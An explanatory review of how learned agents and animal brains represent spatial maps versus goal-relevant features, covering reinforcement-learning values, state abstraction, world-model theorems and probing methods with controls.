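# Spatial maps and goal-relevant features in the internal representations of learned agents

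## What is the difference between mapping a space and marking what matters in it?

A learned agent is a system that learned how to choose actions through training, rather than following rules that a person wrote. Examples include a robot that learned to cross a room by trial and error and a language model that steers a marker through a maze by writing "left" or "up". Most current learned agents run on neural networks, which turn each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and compute an action from them. A representation is a pattern in those activations that carries information about the agent's input or situation.

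An agent navigating to a goal might represent where things are, which things matter for reaching the goal, or both. People easily confuse the two, since a good navigator seems to need both and a single pattern can carry both. The difference shows when the goal changes but the layout doesn't, because what matters can then change while the map stays the same. It also matters in practice, since an agent could have a perfect floor plan yet represent the top of a staircase no differently from any other square of floor.

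### Agents, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of a tutorial on the subject, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial description. For example, a robot's camera image is an observation, while the state also includes whatever is behind the robot. An action is a move available to the agent, and a policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state or, more realistically, the observation. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a single number that measures how good or bad the current state is.

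Training aims to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time. The return is usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Stanford's *RL Basics* gives the rule of thumb that such an agent effectively looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, or about ten steps when γ is 0.9.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a particular policy, and the value function assigns this number to each state. By the Bellman equation, a state's value equals the reward there plus the discounted value of the state the agent reaches next. Value therefore spreads backwards from a reward one possible move at a time, shrinking by the factor γ at each move, and cannot pass through walls.

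### What makes a map metric

In mathematics, a metric is a rule that assigns a distance d(x, y) to every pair of points and meets three conditions. The distance from a point to itself is zero, and the distance between different points is positive. Distance is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). Distance also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), which means that going from x to y through z is never shorter than going directly.

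Straight-line distance meets all of these conditions. Shortest-path distance, which counts the steps an agent has to take, also meets them as long as the agent can undo every move. A one-way door breaks the symmetry. The word "metric" alone doesn't specify which of these distances a representation encodes, and claims that a network "has a spatial map" are often vague about this too. A metric map is a representation from which an observer can recover positions and distances in a space, regardless of the agent's goal, but one still has to say which distances.

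Much state information does not describe distance. Whether a door is locked, or whether the agent is carrying the key, can greatly change path distances without changing any coordinates.

Flexible navigation also does not require a true metric. Huffman, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *All Eyes on the Hippocampus*, review findings that people sometimes judge the distance from A to B differently from the distance from B to A, and that they overestimate distances across a boundary compared with distances inside one room. Because of these errors, some psychologists describe a "cognitive graph", a network of places and links, instead of a Euclidean map. "Cognitive map" is an older, looser term for any internal model of an environment that supports flexible navigation. In machine learning, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* and similar probing studies use the term more narrowly, for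 the map that researchers decode from activations.

The map in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is a grid. A probe, a small decoder that reads activations, labels each cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor.

### What makes a feature salient

Task-relevant salience is the extent to which a representation marks or enlarges a feature because that feature bears on the agent's goal. A representation might mark the goal with a direction in activation space that is active only there. It enlarges the area around the goal by devoting more of its capacity to it, so that two neighbouring positions beside the goal are represented more differently than two equally close positions in an empty corner.

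*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of two people on the same busy street. One wants to cross and needs to know where the crossing is and what the pedestrian signal shows. The other wants a taxi and needs to know which oncoming vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. The street's geometry is the same for both, but they need different information. State abstraction formalizes this idea as a rule that merges world states when a given purpose doesn't require telling them apart.

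"Salience" has two other meanings that can be confused with this one. In the psychology of perception, a salient thing is conspicuous, such as a flashing sign that draws the eye whatever the viewer is doing. A grey key on a grey floor is hardly conspicuous, but it is highly relevant to an agent facing a locked door. In machine learning, a "saliency map" is usually a heat map over an input image that estimates how strongly each pixel affected some output. It doesn't show what the activations between input and output represent, and a network can represent a feature that has no effect on that output.

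Amir and colleagues go further than the street example requires. They propose that an agent's description of the world and its evaluation of the world arise together from its goals, so the agent never has a neutral map to which goals are added later. If they are right about every kind of agent, the distinction between mapping and marking is only a convenience for the observer. Their proposal is theoretical and comes with a review of supporting literature, and recordings from animals are relevant to it.

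### A goal behind a wall

In a hypothetical grid, an agent moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. It stands at S, and the goal G is the next cell to the north. A thin wall runs between them across the whole grid, and its only gap is four cells to the east. The shortest route from S to G therefore takes nine steps, with four east, one north through the gap and four back west. A third cell, F, lies nine cells due north of G across open floor.

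Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, the episode ends at G, and the discount is 0.9. By the Bellman rule, G has a value of 1, the cell beside it 0.9, and the next 0.81. The cell just north of the gap has a value of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. From there the path continues through the gap and back along the wall to S, which has a value of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Using straight-line distance would give S a value of 0.9, which is wrong because the agent can't get from S to G in one move.

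The figure depends on how the reward is assigned. Huffman and colleagues attach it to the goal state, as here. If a designer instead assigns it to the last move, with the first move at time 0, the value is 0.9⁸, about 0.43. The figure also assumes the agent follows the best policy. An agent that moved at random would arrive much later on average, and the value of S under that policy would be lower.

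Suppose one network represents only position, a second only path distance, and a third only value. The table gives the separation between each pair of cells.

| Pair of cells | Straight-line distance | Shortest path, in steps | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and G | 1 | 9 | 0.61 |
| S and F | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| G and F | 9 | 9 | 0.61 |

The straight-line code puts S beside G, while the path code puts them nine steps apart. The value code puts S and F in the same spot, although they are on opposite sides of the wall and the agent should go east from one and south from the other. The agent therefore cannot choose a move from the value of its current cell alone. It has to either compare the values of neighbouring cells, which takes some knowledge of which cells are adjacent, or store a separate value for each action. An agent with accurate action values can choose the action with the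 largest value without a map.

Changing the set-up shows what each code depends on. If the reward moves to F, the value of G falls from 1 to 0.39 and that of S from 0.39 to 0.15, but every distance in the table stays the same. If the reward stays at G and a locked door blocks the gap, the path from S to G disappears and the value of every cell south of the wall drops to zero, but the coordinates stay the same.

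A pure value code is an extreme case of a representation shaped by the task. A less extreme one would keep the coordinates and also mark the gap as important. On a uniform metric map, the gap is one cell among many, even though every route from S to the goal passes through it.

### Maps and goals in animal brains

Researchers studied this problem in rats long before they studied it in networks. As *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) recounts, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats carry a cognitive map of a maze, because they could find shortcuts and because well-fed rats learned routes while exploring without reward. Learning without reward would be expected if the map is independent of the goal. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular location. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel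 then argued in 1978 that the hippocampus is Tolman's map. They meant "map" literally, and *New Approaches to 3D Vision* quotes their claim that its metric is Euclidean. Grid cells, which researchers described in 2005 in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations in a regular hexagonal pattern, and they seemed to provide the map's measure of distance.

Tolman wanted a map that guides behaviour, and *Complementary Roles of Hippocampus and Medial Entorhinal Cortex in Episodic Memory* points out that such a map ought to signal where the current goals are. But place cells seemed to signal where the animal was, not where it meant to go.

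Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals*, tested whether goals distort the spatial metric that grid cells are thought to provide. Each day their rats learned three new hidden food locations on a familiar board, and the team compared neural activity before and after learning, with no food on the board. In 89% of grid cells, at least one firing location had shifted significantly towards a goal. The shift was strongest close to a goal and hardly detectable beyond about 30 cm. Rats spend more time where they remember food, but the shift remained when the team used a model of firing to account for changes in path, speed and heading. It also lasted overnight in entorhinal cortex, though not in CA1, the part of the hippocampus they recorded.

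Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (2019), in *Remembered Reward Locations Restructure Entorhinal Spatial Maps*, found that entorhinal maps reorganised around a learned reward location, and that an observer could then decode the rat's position near that location more accurately. In that experiment, salience improved the map's metric information, at least locally, rather than damaging it.

In people, the structure of a task can distort the brain's map of space. In *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus*, Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues (2023) scanned 27 volunteers who steered a figure through four connected rooms in search of two rewards. A cue told them whether the rewarded rooms lay in the same row or the same column. Parietal and prefrontal activity preserved the square layout of the rooms. In the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex, activity patterns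 became more similar for rooms that the cue linked as possible goals, so north and south rooms had similar patterns under one cue, and east and west rooms did under the other. A simulated place code that combined the current location with upcoming goal locations reproduced the effect. Participants with stronger hippocampal compression also tended to choose the right room first (a correlation of 0.43). This is suggestive, but a correlation across 27 people can't show that the compression caused the better choices. Brain scans also pool the activity of many neurons, so the result doesn't show whether single cells combine location and goal signals.

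Not every study finds that spatial maps encode goals. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* describes the earlier evidence as mixed and suggests that goal coding depends on task demands, the novelty of the goal and how stereotyped the animal's paths are. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* reports no clear bias towards the goal zone in the entorhinal and postrhinal neurons it examined. The destination may be encoded largely in other brain areas. *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals* (Basu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2021) found neurons in rats whose activity represents the next destination throughout a journey, and even predicts the wrong destination at the start of a mistaken run. Experience probably matters too. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) trained a predictive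 model on the paths of real mice. The paths of exploring mice produced a spatially organised code, while those of reward-driven mice produced a disrupted one.

The clearest evidence that a spatial map and goal information can coexist comes from *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues, 2026). Rats ran back and forth along the same straight track while the middle of three goals changed from block to block. A decoder trained on all blocks together located the rat with an average error of 12.6 cm, compared with 12.7 cm for decoders trained on each block separately, so the positional code survived when the goal moved. This counts against the strong reading of Amir and colleagues, at least for this part of the brain and this sort of change in goal. About 40% of the cells with stable spatial tuning also changed how strongly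 they fired when the goal changed, so the strength of their firing carried some information about the goal.

Across the whole population, position accounted for 40.1% of the variance in activity and the goal block for 4.9%, along nearly perpendicular directions. When the team silenced a thalamic region that links prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, the goal signal shrank but spatial coding did not. The bursts of firing that precede a run also became less biased towards the upcoming goal, so the goal signal evidently had some effect, even though it accounted for only about an eighth as much variance as position. Since one population can hold both kinds of information, one has to ask how much of each an agent's activations contain and, separately, which of it affects what the agent does next. Asking only whether the agent has a map or a sense of what matters is too coarse.

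## How much of the world must an agent represent to act well?

Recordings from rats suggest that one population of neurons can carry both a map and a goal signal, but they don't show how much of either the animal needs. For artificial agents, theorists have proved that an agent can act perfectly while ignoring almost everything about its surroundings, including much of their geometry. They have also proved a result that seems to conflict with this one, that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

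The first result rests on state abstraction. An abstraction φ gives each world state s a code φ(s) and treats states with the same code as identical. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, give the example of someone reading about objects in boxes, who could remember where each object is or only how many objects each box holds. The counts are enough to answer questions about numbers, but not to work out what each box will hold after somebody moves the key to box C, because they don't record where the key was.

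### Levels of state abstraction

Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that this action leads to state s′. The most detailed representation is the raw state, which keeps every state distinct.

Model-irrelevance merges two states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every class x′ of merged states,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a),

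where both sums run over the states s′ in x′. In words, each action earns the same reward from either state and has the same chance of landing in each class. An agent with this code can predict its rewards and its future classes under any sequence of actions. Li and colleagues call the level "world-irrelevant", meaning that the details it drops are irrelevant to the world's dynamics. The name is a little generous. A detail that never affects the reward, directly or by way of something else, can vanish from this code, and the agent then can't predict that detail at all.

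Q∗-irrelevance merges states s₁ and s₂ when Q∗(s₁, a) = Q∗(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The merged states preserve the value of each action, and so how much return the agent would lose by taking the second-best one. They don't preserve where each action leads, and the values are of little use once the goal changes.

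π∗-irrelevance only requires that π∗(s₁) = π∗(s₂), so that the same action is best in both states. An agent with this code knows what to do but not how much depends on it, or what to try if something blocks the best action.

An agent that has finished learning needs to represent only the best action in each state. An agent that still has to plan or learn can go wrong if it represents only that. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises the known results for representations that merge states of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards. Planning over the merged states still gives an optimal policy if the representation preserves rewards and transitions, all optimal action values, or just the best action and its value. If it preserves only the best action, planning can produce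 a poor policy, and so can Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience.

States with the same best action may have very different values. Suppose "east" is the best move both in a room beside the prize and in a room twenty steps away. A planner that merges the two rooms and assigns them one value will overrate the far room and underrate the near one, and may send the agent to the wrong room.

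Walsh and colleagues use a test grid that distinguishes the levels. It includes a colour that affects only the penalty for changing the colour, which the agent has no need to do. A representation of all optimal action values has to include the colour, while a representation of only the best action and its value can omit it. A representation of the best action alone also drops one of the two spatial coordinates, and planning with the remaining coordinate gives a suboptimal policy.

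All these rules require exact equality, but in many environments no two situations are exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies codes that merge similar states, though the resulting behaviour is only near-optimal.

### A kitchen with a lamp and a stove

A hypothetical robot moves around a kitchen laid out as an open 5×5 grid. It can move north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Every move gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal in the south-west corner. The kitchen has a lamp, which is on or off, and a stove, which is hot or cold. Neither changes during an episode or affects movement. There are 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 raw states.

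A code that preserves rewards and transitions needs 25 classes, one for each cell. It can omit the lamp and the stove because they don't affect any reward or move. It can't merge any two cells, even if they are equally far from the goal. For example, a step west from the cell east of the goal ends the episode, while a step west from the cell north of the goal hits the wall.

A code for Q∗ needs 21 classes. From each of the nine inner cells, a move west or south brings the robot one step closer to the goal, and a move north or east takes it one step further away. Inner cells at the same distance from the goal therefore have identical action values, so the nine cells fall into five classes. The 16 outer cells stay separate because those at the same distance from the goal differ in which moves are wasted against a wall. With this code the robot can't distinguish the three inner cells four steps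 from the goal, although a step west takes it to the west wall from only one of them.

Four classes are enough to preserve the set of best actions. West and south are equally good in 16 cells, only west is best in the four cells along the south wall, only south is best in the four along the west wall, and no move is needed at the goal. The cell diagonally next to the goal now has the same code as the far corner, although one is two steps from the goal and the other eight. If the robot needs only one best action for each cell, two classes are enough until it reaches the goal, since it can go west until it meets the wall and then go south.

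A second version of the task puts the stove in the centre cell and penalises the robot each time it enters that cell while the stove is hot. The table compares the two versions.

| What the code preserves | Classes, no penalty | Classes, penalty for the hot stove |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state | 100 | 100 |
| Rewards and transitions | 25 | 49 |
| All optimal action values | 21 | 25 |
| Best actions and their value | 16 | 18 |
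| Best actions only | 4 | 4 |

The code for rewards and transitions now has to separate hot from cold in each of the 24 cells where the episode continues, plus one class for the goal. This gives 24 × 2 + 1 = 49 classes, and moving the stove to any other cell except the goal would not change the count. The code for Q∗ grows by only four classes, one for each cell next to the stove. From everywhere else, the robot has an equally short route around the stove, so the heat changes no action value.

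The code for best actions doesn't grow. The heat changes the best actions in only two cells, east and north of the stove. In the east cell, going west is no longer acceptable, so the robot should go south. The code already had an "only south" class for the cells along the west wall. The robot avoids the stove perfectly, but an observer reading "only south" in its code can't tell whether there is a wall or a hot stove to the west.

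The stove is equally hot in both versions of the kitchen, but the minimal code includes a hazard only if it affects reward, either directly or by changing which rewards the agent can reach. Even then, the code may represent the hazard oddly. If the hot stove destroyed the robot and ended the episode without a penalty, the wrecked robot would be in the same class as the robot at the goal, because neither would receive any more penalties for moving.

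Predicting more of what the robot sees would not necessarily help it act well. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a latent state, the compressed internal code a world model or policy operates on, can be sufficient for prediction but not for control. If the robot's camera can't register heat, its latent state could be enough to predict every future image and still be the same for a hot stove and a cold one. In principle, the robot could instead keep an exact belief state, the probability of every possible world state given everything it has seen and done. Kim notes that this supports both prediction and optimal control for any reward that depends on the world state, provided the agent also knows how the environment works.

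*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction. A robot might track its own position precisely but mark the stove only as something to avoid.

### Models that are right only about value

A world model, a learned model that predicts how the situation changes when the agent acts, can also leave out parts of the world. Researchers usually train these models to predict the next state as accurately as possible. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) instead propose judging a model by the values it produces in planning.

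Their definition uses the Bellman operator of a policy π, which takes any function v that assigns numbers to states and looks one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = E[R(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where E is the expected value, A is the action the policy picks, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount. A model has its own version of the operator, T̃_π, which uses the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if T̃_π v = T_π v for every policy in Π and every function in V.

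Such a model can be wrong about what happens. Suppose a door leads with equal probability to a room worth 2 or a room worth 6, but the model predicts that it always leads to a third room worth 4. The expected value is 4 either way, so the model's error doesn't affect it. The error does matter under a second value function that assigns 1 to the first two rooms and 0 to the third, because the true expected value is then 1 and the model's is 0.

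Adding a policy or function to Grimm and colleagues' test can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and they also bound how fast it shrinks. If the rewards are known, matching m independent policies on k independent functions leaves at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free numbers in the transition model, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 states and four actions, the model starts with 39,600 free numbers. Matching four policies on 50 functions leaves at most 20,000, and matching the same policies on 100 functions leaves none, so only the true model remains. Four policies are enough because together they can cover every action, with one always going north, another always going south, and so on.

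Value equivalence is useful in practice because a small model can use its limited capacity for what affects planning. The team trained rank-limited models, which can't express every pattern of transitions, on data from random behaviour in small test environments, including a four-room grid and a pole-balancing task. Planning with value-equivalent models generally gave better policies, sometimes much better, than planning with models trained to predict transitions. In the four-room grid and a simple catching game, the advantage was largest when the models were most restricted.

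Narrowing the choice to the single true model requires testing models on arbitrary functions, and an agent with one task has no use for most of those functions. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues require only that the model give the correct value function for each policy in the set. Many different models can meet this requirement, even when the set includes every policy. If a variable doesn't affect the value of any policy in the set, the model can give it any dynamics. In the penalty-free kitchen, a model in which the lamp flickers at random would pass, as long as no policy in the set reacts to the lamp.

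Despite such errors, planning with any model that gets the values right for all deterministic policies gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. However, Grimm and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail if the model gets the value of even one of these policies wrong, because that policy might be the only optimal one. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found a related weakness in MuZero, a game-playing system with a model of this kind. Its value predictions became less accurate for policies unlike those that had collected its data.

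### Why broad competence requires a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep looking at it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this can't work for an agent that is competent at enough different goals. Their term "world model" means an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which is more than a representation of its current state.

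They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other. The agent sees the full state and always picks the same action given the same history and goal.

The agent's goals are sequences of subgoals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and turning on the dishwasher in the next step, or either-or combinations of such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

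Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate each transition probability P. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.01 at depth 5,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals, because a larger goal depth n offsets a larger δ.

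In the proof, an experimenter estimates transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose the experimenter wants to know the probability that a move east from a certain tile succeeds. The agent's goal is to attempt the move ten times and get either at most r successes or more than r, and its first action commits it to one of the two. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is about 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is about 0.62. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than r" up to r = 6 and switches at r = 7, which gives the experimenter an estimate of 7/10. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition model. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

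Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents broke the assumptions, since each failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, although an environment with 20 states is very small.

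A better-known claim of this kind, the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic. A controller that does the same thing in every state would satisfy the theorem.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. An agent with δ = ½ could decide every bet by tossing a coin, so an experimenter could learn nothing from its choices. The paper also shows that much simpler goals suffice for deterministic agents. The experimenter can have the agent choose between making an outcome happen r times in a row and making it fail to happen s times in a row, which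 compares Pʳ with (1 − P)ˢ. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

The result also extends to environments that the agent can't fully see, even one where all states look identical, because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states and have no deadline. The agent only needs to judge at the start which side of the bet is more likely. After its first action, it can act at random until the required states have occurred, and it may succeed without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

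### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals extend only to the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal of the form "reach one of these states with your next action" while its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem also does not apply to an agent with one narrow goal, such as the kitchen robot with its four classes, because the proof needs a whole family of goals.

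Some of the other gaps matter for safety. The theorem assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments with irreversible accidents, such as a fall that wrecks the robot. The bound is also weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, it is about 0.02, twice the probability, so it allows a recovered model in which the event never happens. The agent also doesn't have to understand causes. If two things always change together, it can reach its goals without knowing which causes the other.

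The theorem also shows only that an observer can recover a model from the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues add that the model must be encoded in the network's activations, since the policy is a function of them. But the recovery procedure gives the agent many different goals. While the agent pursues any one of them, its activations might carry only the information that goal requires, with the rest stored in the network's weights.

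### How many goals the agent has to serve

The two results are compatible because they concern agents with different ranges of goals. If r lists the reward in each state and P_π holds the transition probabilities under policy π, the value function is v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. With a single r, many different transition matrices can give the same v, which is why a value-equivalent model may misrepresent the lamp. If a model has to give the right v for every possible r, the inverse matrix must be right, and so must P_π. A model that meets this requirement for one policy per action must be the true model.

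Only some kinds of breadth have this effect. Suppose the kitchen robot may have to go to any of the 25 cells, and the stove carries no penalty. It must then tell all 25 cells apart, so its code is close to a complete floor plan, but it can still ignore the lamp and the stove, however many destinations are added. It would have to represent the stove if some reward depended on the heat. If the robot could also work both switches, and its goals included settings of the lamp and the stove, it would have to tell all 100 states apart.

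These counts are lower limits on what an agent needs, and a trained network may represent more. A network that learned only to reach the corner might well carry information about the stove, perhaps because the stove was in its camera image and nothing in training penalised keeping it. We would have to measure a particular network to find out whether it does.

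## How can researchers tell what a network represents and uses?

Researchers can try to read a variable, such as the goal's position, from a network's activations. They can also change the activations and see whether the agent acts differently. Successfully reading a variable is weaker evidence than it seems, and most of the methods below are designed to compensate for that.

### Training a probe

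Researchers train a probe, or decoder, on the activations of a frozen network. To test whether a maze-running agent represents the goal's position, they run it on a few thousand mazes and record the activations at one layer and one moment, such as just before the agent picks a move. They label each recording with the goal's true position, which they know because they built the mazes, and train the probe to predict that label. They should then test the probe on new mazes, because a probe trained on recordings from the same maze may only be recognising the maze.

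The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the largest sum. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

A probe's high accuracy on new mazes doesn't show that the network learned anything, because the goal's position is in the network's input and even random weights pass on much of that input. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used a linear decoder to read a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that this also happens with spatial position. They picked random points in a square, turned each point's coordinates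 into 256 numbers with a fixed random formula, and fed the numbers to a small untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear decoder recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence of learning.

The probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. They therefore trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that the probe could only memorise. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy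 and random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is very weak evidence about what the network represents. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected its accuracy.

In a grid, a probe can memorise coordinates. If every maze has a wall around its edge, a probe can label the edge correctly without using the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem with positions in a chain of reasoning, using two controls that would also work for grids. The first gives each position a fixed random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. The second shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. In a grid, this would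 preserve how often each cell is a wall but break the link between the labels and the particular maze, so a probe could outperform the control only by using information about that maze.

For coordinates and distances, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets to get a control error, then reports 1 − (probe error ÷ control error). For example, a probe error of two cells and a control error of five cells give a score of 0.6.

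These controls have limits. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but even an untrained network can encode a property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Its prompting method scored 74% on these labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method was not prone to learning the task itself. A careful study would use both an untrained network and control labels, because they rule out different explanations.

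### What a gap between linear and nonlinear probes shows

If a linear probe beats its controls, the variable is available in a form that later layers can easily use, since they also start by taking weighted sums. If only an MLP probe succeeds, the network may encode the variable nonlinearly. This is the usual interpretation, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a large gap between the two probes this way. Alternatively, the MLP may have memorised more or computed the variable itself. Given activations that contain only the coordinates of the agent and the goal, an MLP could learn to compute the straight-line distance between them, even if the network never did.

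A probe's form also affects what it can detect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a probe that receives an activation and the coordinates of one cell, then predicts what is in that cell. For a fixed activation, a linear probe's scores are flat planes over the grid, so the probe can predict each label in only one convex region. It therefore can't correctly label two walls with open floor between them, or a goal with open floor on both sides, even if the activation stores the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers. An MLP doesn't have this restriction, so the restriction could explain some of the accuracy gap between the two probes. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would help test this.

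A failed linear probe does not show that the network lacks the information, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example, since it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it in *Representation biases* to show that a system can compute with information that no simple decoder could read, though they add that the method is too slow for many practical uses.

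### One goal cell among 225

Suppose a probe uses an agent's activations to label each cell of a 15×15 grid "goal" or "other". If the activations locate the goal only to within a 3×3 block, with all nine cells equally likely, then even the cells in that block are more likely to be "other". A probe that always answers "other" is right about 224 of the 225 cells, or 99.6%. To prevent this, researchers often rebalance the training data by repeating the rare "goal" examples, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* does.

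Here, rebalancing gives each goal cell 224 times the weight of any other cell. Within the block, the goal then outweighs the eight other cells by 224 to 8, so the probe labels all nine cells "goal". Recall is the share of goal cells that the probe finds, and precision is the share of cells labelled "goal" that are goal cells.

| Training data | Cells labelled "goal" | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
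| Original frequencies | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| Rebalanced | 9 | 100% | 11% |

The activations are the same in both rows. Suppose the grid also has 90 walls, and a similar probe finds 63 of them but mislabels 15 open cells as walls. This probe has 70% recall and 81% precision. The goal probe has higher recall but lower precision than the wall probe, so its high recall doesn't show that the network encodes the goal more sharply than the walls.

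Other measures don't settle the comparison, because the activations give more information about the walls but a larger share of what there is to know about the goal. Narrowing the goal's position from 225 cells to nine gives about 4.6 of the 7.8 bits needed to know it exactly, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If walls are placed at random and the probe's errors are independent, its wall labels give about 62 of the roughly 218 bits needed to know the walls exactly. A fairer comparison pairs the goal with an irrelevant object that also occupies one cell per grid, and reports how far the probe's best guess is from the true position of each.

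### Designs that separate map from salience

A probe may decode the goal's location from a full map with the goal marked on it, or from the goal's coordinates alone. Researchers can separate the map from the goal by moving the goal while keeping the walls fixed. If a position decoder trained with the goal in one corner still works after the goal moves, the positional code is largely independent of the goal. Golipour and colleagues used this logic when they decoded rats' positions across goal blocks. If the activations for neighbouring locations instead spread apart around each new goal location, the goal is changing the map.

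Moving the goal also changes the network's input, so its activations would change even if it did not use the goal. The experiment therefore needs an object that is just as conspicuous but irrelevant to the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* includes some grids with a key but no door. Researchers still have to check the agent's behaviour, because an irrelevant object can attract the agent. The language model in that study picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Comparing grids with and without a locked door would keep the key's appearance the same and change only its relevance.

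Researchers can separate position from value by comparing places that have the same action values. In the kitchen with no penalty for the stove, the three inner cells four steps from the goal have identical action values. A network whose activations distinguish these cells has kept positional information that the task doesn't require. Researchers can also hold position fixed and change the action values by locking a door, as in the earlier grid.

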